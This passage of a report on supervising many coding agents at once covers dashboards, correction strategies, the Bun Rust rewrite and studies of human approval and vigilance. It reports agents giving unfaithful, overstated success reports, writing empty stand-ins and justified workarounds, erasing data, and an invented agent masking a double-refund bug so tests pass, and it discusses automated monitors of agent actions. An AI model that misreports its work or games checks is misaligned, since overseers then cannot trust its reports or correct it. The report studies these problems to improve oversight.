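The differences in the last three rows are too small to distinguish from chance, though with only 16 participants, the experiment can't rule out a moderate improvement in control. The contrast is still informative, because the same people reported gains of about 2.6 points in noticing signals and following progress. ParallelPilot helped them see the agents' activity but gave them little new evidence for judging the work. For verifying output, four participants preferred ParallelPilot, three preferred Copilot alone, and nine found the two equally easy.

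The dashboard may not explain the higher output. Participants whose planning and coordination ratings improved most also tended to gain most in tickets per minute. Better monitoring ratings were correlated with feeling more efficient, but not detectably with completing more tickets. These correlations suggest that much of the gain came from the planning view, which keeps agents from interfering with each other. But the evidence is weak because the group was so small, and the experiment tested all the parts together, so it can't isolate the planning view's effect.

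The number of completed tickets is also a weak measure of quality. The researchers checked that each ticket had led to a corresponding change, but participants did not have to review or merge code. In practice, a developer who finishes 63% more tickets per minute also has more to review. The short sessions probably made it easier to remember what each agent was doing than it would be over a working day. However, the six-ticket limit may have hidden part of the gain, since most participants using ParallelPilot ran out of work.

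Several participants felt less familiar with the code when they used the tool. Two explained that switching between terminals and piecing together what each agent had done normally refreshed their memory. A third described "giving up my internal representation" of the work. One of the two people who did not prefer ParallelPilot worried about losing control and felt they had thought less hard. The tool removed tedious work, but some of that work had kept developers informed.

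### How reliable agents' reports are

Most displays rely at some point on the agent's own report of its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports with the logs behind them and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. A report typically makes several claims, and the error rates the paper gives for its automatic detector imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

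To find out what goes wrong, they also examined 339 claims from cases in which a user had challenged an agent and the agent had admitted the problem. Overstated success accounted for 69%. The agents had rarely invented their work outright, and many false claims stood next to real edits and passing tests:

- An agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to a branch in the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request remained unchanged.
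- An agent reported that a fix was running in production and healthy. The health check had passed for the previous version, and the new one had not started.
- An agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it.

A passing test result would not have exposed any of these. The tests and checks were real, but they applied to a different place, version or condition from the one in the report.

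Once a user objected, sorting out the problem took another 4.3 user messages on average and a median of about six minutes of recorded agent time. A false report therefore adds unplanned interaction time for the supervisor. Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim of success include the version it applies to, the conditions of the check and anything still unverified. The plugin report would then have listed startup in the real program as untested.

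Reports also omit most of what agents do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with logs from 5,851 sessions and found that the messages mentioned about one action in eleven. This may be reasonable, since few developers want a list of every file an agent opened. More worryingly, the proportion was the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so developers can't use a sparse report as a sign that something went wrong.

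They then tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of actions, such as reading, editing and running commands, and measured whether the report fitted the plan or the log better. In general, reports did not resemble the plan more than the log. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the better its report fitted the plan relative to the log. This is a problem because a supervisor most needs an accurate report when the work hasn't gone as planned.

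Agents' reports may also improve more slowly than their code. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reports in 23% of their episodes. Misalignment became less common over the study period, which ended in April 2026, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. That share may have grown only because other mistakes declined faster.

These three studies all draw on SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs, so they are not fully independent. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions. The results may not hold for other agents or for private company code.

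### Stated reasoning and summaries by other models

In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, a supervisor would have had little reasoning to check an agent's report against. Only 11.5% of the sessions displayed any, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that it was a summary of the model's thinking. A supervisor would need to treat even complete reasoning with care, because earlier research they cite found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer.

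A second model can read the log in the supervisor's place, but how reliable it is depends on how people use it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model decide whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not settle. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 66, while people checking by hand accepted 36. They disagreed on 44, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

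Yang and colleagues had more success with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 21% of its alarms were false. When they told it to check specific points, such as whether a test result belonged to the version in the report, it caught 87%, and 9% of its alarms were false. In one case, an agent had promised a list that loads more entries as the user scrolls but had built a "Load more" button. Only the guided check caught the mismatch.

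Even a perfect check of this kind only compares the report with the log, so it won't catch a misunderstanding of the task if the agent describes its work honestly.

### Agent view and Symphony

Agent view is a Claude Code screen for managing several sessions, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 as a research preview. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, it shows what every session is doing and which ones need input. The example screen in the documentation groups sessions under "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed", and each row has a name, the latest status or question, and a time. This addresses the missed questions from the interviews, because a waiting agent no longer looks like a finished one. A developer can open any row to read the full conversation and reply.

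The "Completed" group contains sessions that have finished, failed or stopped, according to Greyling's *Claude Code Agent View*. A guide with the same title explains that the icon's colour distinguishes these outcomes. A separate dot shows whether the pull request has passed its automated checks, and Greyling's rule for it is "Green dot, you merge. Yellow dot, you look." The rule is quick to apply, but it treats test results as enough to judge whether the code is correct and serves its purpose. Developers in the Microsoft interviews also relied on test results in this way.

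OpenAI's Symphony uses its task board as the main view, which brings the display closer to the purpose of the work. But Kotliarskyi and colleagues specify that the agent usually changes a task's status itself, so the task's position on the board is partly a self-report.

Symphony's specification also allows for a separate status display, which should show only data the orchestrator holds: running sessions, the number of turns, retries, running time and the amount of text processed. A turn counts as a success if it ends normally, even if the agent finished by reporting that it could not reproduce the fault.

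| | Agent view | Symphony | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entry represents | A session | A task | A task in the plan |
| An agent's question appears | Under "Needs input", with its text | As the team decides | On a blinking yellow card |
| A finished entry means | The session has finished, failed or stopped | The agent has usually moved the task itself | The developer has confirmed the result |
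| Evidence behind the entry | Full conversation and check results | Logs and a review package | Terminal, session memory and raw log |

In Symphony's example configuration for trusted environments, a question from an agent counts as a failure, and the orchestrator retries the task. A developer who sees repeated retries may suspect a technical fault when the agent only needs an answer.

The review package comes closest to showing whether the work serves its purpose, since a product manager can see from its video that a button is in the wrong place. But the video shows only the situation that the agent recorded.

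### Ten agents, all complete

Suppose the online shop's moderator returns from lunch to the following invented screen. Every row shows "Completed" and a green dot for passing checks.

| Agent | Task | Latest status | Time | Files changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept addresses without a house number | Relaxed the address check | 18 min | 3 |
| 2 | Retry failed price imports | Import now resumes after a lost connection | 1 h 52 min | 9 |
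| 3 | Split the order list into pages | List now shows 50 orders per page | 31 min | 4 |
| 4 | Upgrade the payment library | Upgraded the library and updated all calls | 47 min | 38 |
| 5 | Translate the returns page into French | Added the French text | 12 min | 2 |
| 6 | Show stock levels in search results | Added the stock level to each result | 26 min | 5 |
| 7 | Customers get two refund emails | Blocked duplicate emails, 12 tests pass | 16 min | 2 |
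| 8 | Make product photos load faster | Photos now load in smaller sizes | 39 min | 6 |
| 9 | Remove the old newsletter form | Removed the form and its code | 9 min | 11 |
| 10 | Export invoices as a spreadsheet | Added an export button for the accounts team | 34 min | 5 |

Agent 2 took the longest and agent 4 changed the most files, so a moderator with time for two reviews would probably choose those. Both did good work, but agent 7 solved the wrong problem and would probably not be reviewed.

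Customers were getting two emails because the shop was refunding them twice and sending an email for each refund. The agent assumed the email program was sending duplicates, so it blocked any second refund email within an hour. The shop still refunds customers twice, but they no longer get the second email that led them to report the problem.

| Where the moderator looks | What it shows about agent 7 | Does it reveal the mistake? |
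|---|---|---|
| Status row | Completed, with passing checks | No |
| Session summary | The shop sent two emails for one order, and the second is now blocked | No, but it leaves open why there were two |
| Code and tests | Tests send the same email twice and expect one to arrive | Only if the reviewer asks whether the real emails were the same |
| Raw log | The agent opened two customer emails with different refund numbers | Yes, if the reader notices the numbers |
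| Payment records | Two refunds of €40 for one order | Yes |

A model that compares the report with the log might find nothing wrong, since the agent did block the emails and the tests did pass. It could flag the report if it presented the faulty email program as an established cause. Yang and colleagues suggest asking what evidence distinguishes a proposed cause from other possible ones. Agent 7 had no such evidence, because it never checked how many refunds the shop had issued.

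The moderator could check Agent 7's change in a few minutes by cancelling an order in a test copy of the shop and looking at the payment records. The task could also have included an acceptance test requiring one cancelled order to produce one refund and one email. Agent 7's change would have failed that test, so its dot would not have been green.

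## Interrupting, redirecting and undoing agents' work

After checking the payment records, the shop's moderator knows that agent 7 hid the double refunds instead of fixing them. They can now change what the agent does next, the code it has already written, or the instructions that led it to hide the refunds. These corrections differ in how much of the moderator's attention they take and how much work they affect.

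### Five corrections

- **Pause:** stop an agent between actions and keep its session and files as they are.
- **Redirect:** give the agent a new instruction in the same session.
- **Restart:** end the session and begin a new one with a better instruction.
- **Undo:** return the code, or whatever else the agent changed, to an earlier state.
- **Change the process:** edit the instructions, tests, permissions or workflow that produced the error, so that later runs don't repeat it.

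| Correction | Main cost | What it affects | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Seconds, plus an idle agent | The next actions of one session | The error itself |
| Redirect | One message and another review | The rest of one session | Mistaken assumptions in the session's record |
| Restart | A new instruction, and the time already spent | One task | Useful discoveries from the old session |
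| Undo | Little, unless later work depends on the change | Finished work | The cause of the error |
| Change the process | Finding the cause and testing the remedy | Every later run | Work that is already finished |

Most errors need more than one of these interventions. Agent 7 has finished, so there is nothing to pause. The moderator can undo its change, which brings the second email back, and restart the task with an instruction to find out how many refunds the shop issued. Neither step stops another agent from treating a symptom later, so the moderator could also add a line to the instruction file requiring evidence for the cause of every fault.

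The extra line is worth writing if the error occurs often enough. If a manual repair takes 5 minutes and a change to the process takes an hour, the change starts to save time after twelve errors. Three agents may take months to make that many errors, while 60 may make them in a morning.

### When redirecting fails

Redirecting a running agent preserves what it has learned about the task, but also preserves its mistakes. The new instruction is added to the session's record, which still contains the misunderstanding, the plan based on it and perhaps an hour of code that follows the plan. If the moderator writes "the emails are correct, look at the refunds", most of the record is still about the email program.

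Two of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found redirecting agents unreliable. A third said that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent had collected too much context and started "doing random things". Newer models may handle long sessions better, but the resumed session that stalled in Lyu, Yin and Zhang's 2026 experiments suggests the problem persists.

Redirecting is more likely to work when the agent only lacks a detail, such as the number of retries, because nothing in the record contradicts the new detail. If the agent has already built on a false assumption, restarting is usually safer.

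The new session may then repeat the old one's mistakes unless somebody has written them down, and a written record does not always prevent this. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues had TheBotCompany's agents build a program that turns LaTeX, a typesetting language, into PDF files. The planning agent started each time with a fresh context and a list of approaches that had made the pages look less like those of an established program. One entry ruled out a spacing technique for paragraphs. The planner treated section headings as a different case and had a worker try the technique there. The similarity fell from 97.88% to 97.51%, and undoing the change restored it. Seventeen cycles later, the planner proposed the same technique with a different line height, and the similarity fell to 97.31%. The list had described the original failure too narrowly, so restart instructions should include the general lesson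 as well as the specific mistake.

### Why every fix needs another review

Two of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they had to review an agent's code again after every fix, because the agent might have made changes in several places, some of them unnecessary. If a full review takes 10 minutes and the agent needs three rounds of fixes, the developer spends 40 minutes reviewing instead of 10.

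With Git, the version-control program that most projects use, a developer can view only the changes made since the last review. That leaves less to read, but a three-line change can still break something the developer approved an hour ago. Rerunning the automated tests catches some of these faults. Fixing a very small error by hand can be quicker than prompting an agent to do it, because the developer then knows exactly what changed.

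### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how often people interrupt Claude Code. A turn in this study begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 past sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 past sessions) |
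| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 past sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also mentions other possible causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and some newcomers may not yet have changed Claude Code's default setting, which asks for approval. People who dislike working this way may also give up long before their 750th session.

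The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that both interruption rates are low, but turns are short and a session can contain many. If interruptions were independent, a user who interrupts 9% of turns would interrupt at least once in 85% of 20-turn sessions, and a user who interrupts 5% would do so in 64%.

Neither rate measures how well people supervise. If 10 of an agent's 100 turns are going wrong, a developer who interrupts nine of those ten has the same 9% interruption rate as one who interrupts nine harmless turns and misses all ten bad ones. To tell the two developers apart, researchers would need to know which turns needed interrupting and whether the interruptions came in time.

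Users also interrupt agents for mixed reasons. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to an agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to users having received enough help to continue alone. Fewer interventions can also accompany better work. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

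The figures are therefore evidence that experienced users don't generally stop paying attention. Some users still might, because an average could combine people who watch closely with others who approve everything without looking.

### Rewriting Bun with 64 agents

In May 2026, one developer corrected dozens of agents mainly by changing their process. The project was Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser and includes tools for testing and packaging code. It has over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. Memory management mistakes caused recurring crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner estimated that translating Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig by hand would have taken three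 engineers about a year.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to do the rewrite in 11 days. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he is writing about his own employer's product. He also had early access to a new model, Claude Fable 5.

Sumner asked for a literal translation, not a better design, so that his team would recognize the code. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each data field's memory had to last and recorded that in a second file. Other agents checked both documents, and Sumner read them.

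He first tried the method on three files. One agent translated each file, two more looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. A serious fault in the guide would have spoiled only three files at this stage, instead of 1,448.

When Sumner extended the workflow to all 1,448 files, the agents began to interfere with each other after about two minutes. They shared a working copy of the code and used Git commands that affect all of it. One agent ran a command that sets aside all uncommitted changes, another ran one that brings such changes back, and then an agent ran one that discards them. These commands are ordinary for somebody working alone, but here they also affected the other agents' unfinished files.

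Giving each agent its own copy of the code would have filled the disk. So Sumner had Claude edit the workflow to let agents use Git only to commit specific files and to stop them from running slow commands such as the compiler. He later divided the work among four copies with 16 agents each, or about 64 in total.

### Repairing the workflow instead of the files

At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of it worked. The compiler later reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner turned into a queue of tasks. Some agents replaced functions with empty stand-ins instead of fixing them, and some wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner dealt with both habits through one instruction rather than case by case, telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Both habits stopped within a few hours.

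Some of Bun's tests start about 10,000 processes or use up all the network connections a machine allows. Asking the agents to be careful wasn't enough, so Sumner set hard limits on memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

For most of the 11 days, he read the workflows' output and had Claude edit the workflows when he found a problem. He compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code himself but also relied on checking whether the reviewing agents caught discrepancies. At the peak, 64 agents were running in four workflows. Counted by workflow rather than by agent, he was supervising four at once, within the three to five sessions that OpenAI's engineers found comfortable.

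Before merging, Sumner required Bun's complete test suite to pass on all six supported combinations of operating system and processor. The suite makes over a million checks and is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version without translation. Early on, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Once all passed, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged just over a million new lines on 14 May. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

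### Kelley's objections and later use

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) objects that no test suite can justify merging a million lines of unreviewed code. He asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if Bun's tests catch everything, and argues the team could have removed them by spending more time on them. He adds that the work that made Bun's program file smaller had nothing to do with Rust, and that Sumner doesn't say how long the new version takes to compile. Kelley isn't neutral either. He created Zig, Bun had donated $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation, and he writes that relations between the projects had broken down.

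The tests could show that the new version behaved like the old one in the cases they covered, but not that either version was free of bugs. Sumner also lists 19 known regressions (faults that the old version did not have) that the tests missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. In one case, the Zig code performed a necessary step inside a check. Rust omits that kind of check from released versions, so the step disappeared from them too, although test versions still worked.

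"Unreviewed" is an overstatement, since two agents reviewed every translated line and Sumner read many of them, though no person read them all. A commenter in a forum thread about Kelley's essay, also titled *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, says the money paid for a literal port and that turning it into well-designed Rust will cost more. Sumner also expects further work. About 4% of the code is in "unsafe" blocks, where Rust allows operations that it can't guarantee are memory-safe.

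Later use has been encouraging. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. According to Sumner, it starts 10% faster on Linux, but hardly anyone noticed any other change. Willison checked his own copy in July and found that it contained the Rust version. Prisma, which makes database tools, tested a known memory leak in both versions. The old version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions.

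The stable release took longer than the rewrite. It came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Piirainen points out in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that Sumner had announced it for 7 July. Piirainen also counted over 5,000 open pull requests and, in one month, 15,800 commits from Bun's bot and 790 from Sumner. The release included many unrelated features, so the delay can't be blamed on the translation alone.

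Some of the improvements in that release also have little to do with Rust. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code's processor use fell by half and attributes this to changes in how Bun manages memory and schedules its clean-up. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) lists fixes for 166 further issues in October, but that number doesn't show whether the Rust version has more faults than the Zig version would have had.

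Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks others could repeat the method if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code, an extremely robust test suite and money to spend without knowing how well it will work. Bun also had the old program, which served as a nearly complete definition of correct behaviour. The shop's moderator has no such reference for a new price importer, so the agents could repeat a misunderstanding in every file and still pass their tests.

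### Steering without watching

A moderator can also correct agents without interrupting them, by leaving guidance for them to read between stages of work. In TheBotCompany, users file issues in the same tracker that the agents use. Worker agents continue their current tasks, and the planning agent reads the new issues before it sets the next milestone, a unit of work with its own goal.

Leaving guidance for agents to read when the current milestone ends takes little attention but adds a delay. In the four long projects that Lyu, Xiao and colleagues ran, the average milestone took between half an hour and four hours, depending on the project. If all milestones in a project were equally long, guidance left at a random moment would wait half a milestone on average, or between about 15 minutes and two hours. That is soon enough to change the order of features but too late to stop an agent from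 deleting a customer list. For emergencies, TheBotCompany has a reset command that immediately halts all agents, clears the current milestone and returns to planning. The user can then file corrections before work resumes.

The long projects ran for 142 hours without human guidance, so they don't show how well this kind of steering works. The researchers used the tracker only on five benchmark problems, where they filed an automatic judge's results as issues. The planning agent responded with new plans and work. In one case, the judge had stopped a program for being too slow, and the agents replaced it with a compact new design. But a judge's verdict is less ambiguous than a user's remark that the search page "feels wrong".

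TheBotCompany's dashboard also shows each agent's output live. Users who saw a worker going wrong wanted to correct it at once, but the system gave them no way to do so. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues suggest offering several levels of control: issues for people who prefer to leave agents alone, a pause or reset for runaway work, and possibly direct interruption for experts.

When OpenAI's engineers moved to Symphony, they gave up steering agents live. They partly replaced the feedback a person watching would have given by letting the agents test the whole application and operate it in a browser before handing over their work. Kotliarskyi and colleagues say almost nothing is lost when an attempt fails, which is plausible for a quick experiment but leaves out the time someone spends discovering that a polished result solves the wrong problem.

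### What can be undone

A late correction does little harm if the moderator can still undo the result. This is often easy with code, because Git keeps every committed version, but other results are harder to undo.

| What the agent did | Available remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Merged a faulty change | Restore the earlier code | Harm done in the meantime, and later work that relies on the change |
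| Discarded uncommitted work | Look for a copy in a log or an editor | Lost work |
| Deleted live data | Restore a backup | Loss of everything entered since the backup |
| Published a password | Cancel and replace it | Copies, and whatever others did with it |
| Paid or emailed customers | Ask for the money back or send a correction | Money already spent and messages already read |

The moderator can undo agent 7's change in a minute, but every customer who received two refunds while it was live still has the extra money.

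Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of nearly a million agent actions on its platform for developers, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, ten agents that take 100 actions each would take eight irreversible ones. Claude had no information on whether the actions were real or part of a test. A trivial email would also count the same as an erased database in this percentage.

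Dhanorkar and colleagues cite database erasures by an agent from Replit, an online coding platform company, as an example of a large production incident. The collision in the Bun project shows that code can be at risk too, because Git generally cannot restore edits that nobody has committed or set aside. The collision happened two minutes into the run, so little can have been lost, but after an hour it could have destroyed the work of many agents.

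Another Bun fault shows that restoring code doesn't undo its effects. The translation contained a temporary value, marked with a comment saying it would be replaced later, that lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed before Sumner's team repaired the code.

Before agents start work, moderators therefore have to prepare a way to undo it. They can have agents commit often, work on copies of the data, and mark records as deleted for a month before removing them. When moderators can't prepare a way to undo an action, somebody or something has to stop it before it happens, for example with a permission prompt.

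### Tracing a fault to one agent

To prevent a fault from returning, the moderator has to find out where it came from. With many agents, this takes four steps:

1. **Reproduce the fault** with a test that fails whenever it is present.
2. **Find the change that introduced it.** Git can run the test on a version halfway through the history, then halfway through the remaining part, and so on. Searching n versions takes about log₂ n tests, so 1,000 versions need about ten.
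3. **Find the session** that made the change. This requires a record that links the two. TheBotCompany, for example, archives every agent's reports separately.
4. **Find the decision** in that session's log, such as agent 7's assumption that the email program was faulty.

Binary search through the commits works only if the intermediate versions run. Searching the Bun branch's 6,502 commits would take about 13 tests, but the early versions did not compile, so the test would have failed on all of them.

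The search can also identify the wrong agent when two changes together cause a fault. In the earlier price cache example, it would identify whichever agent merged last, although neither agent had information about the other's work.

Responsibility was also shared in the typesetting project. The planner chose the harmful spacing technique, a worker programmed it, and a checking agent approved it because its tests did not compare whole pages, so replacing the worker would not have helped. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues classified 31 failures in their four long projects by hand, and 21 were drops in measured quality like this one. They categorized the failures by what went wrong rather than by which agent caused them.

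A language model can help read the logs. GPT-6 Astra caught most of the false claims in the study by Yang and colleagues when it had specific points to check, but it only had to compare one report with one log. Finding the cause of a failure among ten agents means comparing several logs and deciding which early action mattered, so the model is probably less accurate at that task. The moderator can test the model's answer by undoing the suspected change in a copy of the code and rerunning the failing test. If the test passes, the change was at least part of the cause.

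Agents with the same model and instructions are likely to make the same mistakes, so identifying the kind of mistake may matter more than identifying the agent that made it. Most of Bun's known regressions came from the same kind of translation error, whichever agent had written the code. After finding one such error, a moderator should search the rest of the code for others like it. In the shop, the moderator would check whether other agents have stopped a complaint without finding its cause.

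## How well people catch agents' mistakes

Developers have two regular chances to notice an agent's mistake, when the agent asks permission for an action and when it hands over finished work.

### Approval, review and scrutiny

During a run, the developer approves or denies actions by answering permission prompts. Each decision usually takes seconds and concerns a single action. Review concerns the whole result and can wait until the reviewer has time.

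Approving a command or a code change leaves a record, but the record only shows that somebody clicked a button. Scrutiny means working out what the command or code would do and comparing that with what ought to happen, which a developer should do before clicking. A developer who approves a change after two seconds leaves the same record as one who studies it for ten minutes. A direct way to measure scrutiny is to plant a mistake and see who catches it.

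### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment from August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the test. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had been changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

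The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated check in which a language model judges actions before they run, blocked the command in 937 cases, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it would have allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
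| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check caught alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands the check caught but only 5.2% of those it missed, or six of 116. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Presumably some commands were hard for both to detect.

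The testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. A developer with several agents reaches 50 prompts sooner. If each agent asks for permission six times an hour, the fiftieth prompt comes after more than eight hours with one agent, but after 50 minutes with ten. This assumes that prompts from ten agents tire people as much as the same number from one.

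The testers in the experiment weren't working on their own projects, so they had no customer data to lose and knew little about what belonged in the environment. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably catch more than 13.6%, but the experiment can't show how much more. Differences between testers could also explain part of the decline, if those who clicked fastest had seen the most prompts before the dangerous one appeared.

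Anthropic was also assessing its own product, just before making it the default for most subscribers. A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so false alarms matter too. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had taken a dangerous action the user had not authorized.

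The check also did better than manual approval in data from everyday use. A model reviewed sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, looking for harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, caused by actions the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, flagged sessions are not typical, and people may keep manual approval because their work is risky.

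These objections could narrow the gap between 14% and 89% but are unlikely to close it. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary person clicking through prompts is a weak safeguard. It provides little evidence about how well an expert would check one important command with full attention, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

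Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe commands. The approval rate alone can't show how well users catch the dangerous ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect supervisor would refuse those ten and approve 99.0% of the total. A supervisor who catches dangerous commands at the testers' rate would refuse one or two, let nearly nine through, and approve 99.9% of the total, less than one percentage point more than the perfect supervisor.

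Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so they clearly don't agree to everything. The difference is not a direct measure of attention, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants. Plans are also written in ordinary language and arrive when the user is thinking about the task, while permission prompts can interrupt other work dozens of times a day and often require the user to understand a technical command.

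The contrast still suggests asking for a person's judgement on the plan, since one question about it is likely to get more thought than fifty questions about commands. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Developers who turn off the prompts at least know that nobody is checking, and they avoid the false sense of protection that may come from clicking through them.

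### Why attentive people miss things

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied such lapses since the 1940s. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps, like a clock hand, and report the occasional double step. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that.

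This fall in detection is called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that in Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or prevent it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling reviewers to be more careful after they miss a mistake is therefore unlikely to help much.

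Researchers disagree about why people catch fewer signals the longer they watch. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, or they may start to require more evidence before reporting one. Klein and Feltmate suggest that people may also stop watching for a while, for example because they are daydreaming. The remedy depends on the cause. A clearer display might help a developer who can no longer tell a dangerous command from a safe one, but not a developer who has begun to assume that every command is safe.

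The signals in Mackworth's task were brief, so anyone who looked away missed them. Watching an agent's log scroll past is similar. But a permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it, and a diff stays there as long as the reviewer likes, so looking away doesn't explain why people miss mistakes in them.

People may miss agents' mistakes partly because the mistakes are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists saw showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening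 were found by all six.

The radiologists knew that the second session was a study, so rarity was not the only difference between the sessions. But laboratory experiments have found the same effect. In an artificial baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, misses quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner. Evans and colleagues consider this sensible in most of life, because unlikely explanations are usually wrong.

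As coding agents improve, their mistakes become rarer, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. Even so, fewer mistakes can get through in total, as radiologists' miss rates illustrate. If half of 100 changes are faulty and the reviewer misses 12% of the faults, six get through. If only one change in 100 is faulty and the reviewer misses 30% of the faults, an average of 0.3 get through per 100 changes. However, a developer with better agents may be tempted to run more of them, or to trust them with work where a single fault would do serious damage.

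A team can measure how often its reviewers catch faults by planting known ones in a few changes, counting how many they find, and removing any they miss before the merge. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar audit for hospitals. Planted cases are less certain to make people better at finding real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes people's tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found planted cases no better than a second screener.

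The third mechanism is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated signal instead of looking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a standard definition that includes omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the software didn't report it, and commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice. Someone reviewing agent 7's refund change could make the first error if they stopped looking for problems because the tests passed, and the second if they accepted the agent's explanation that the email program was sending duplicates.

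*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how strongly people can be biased toward accepting AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

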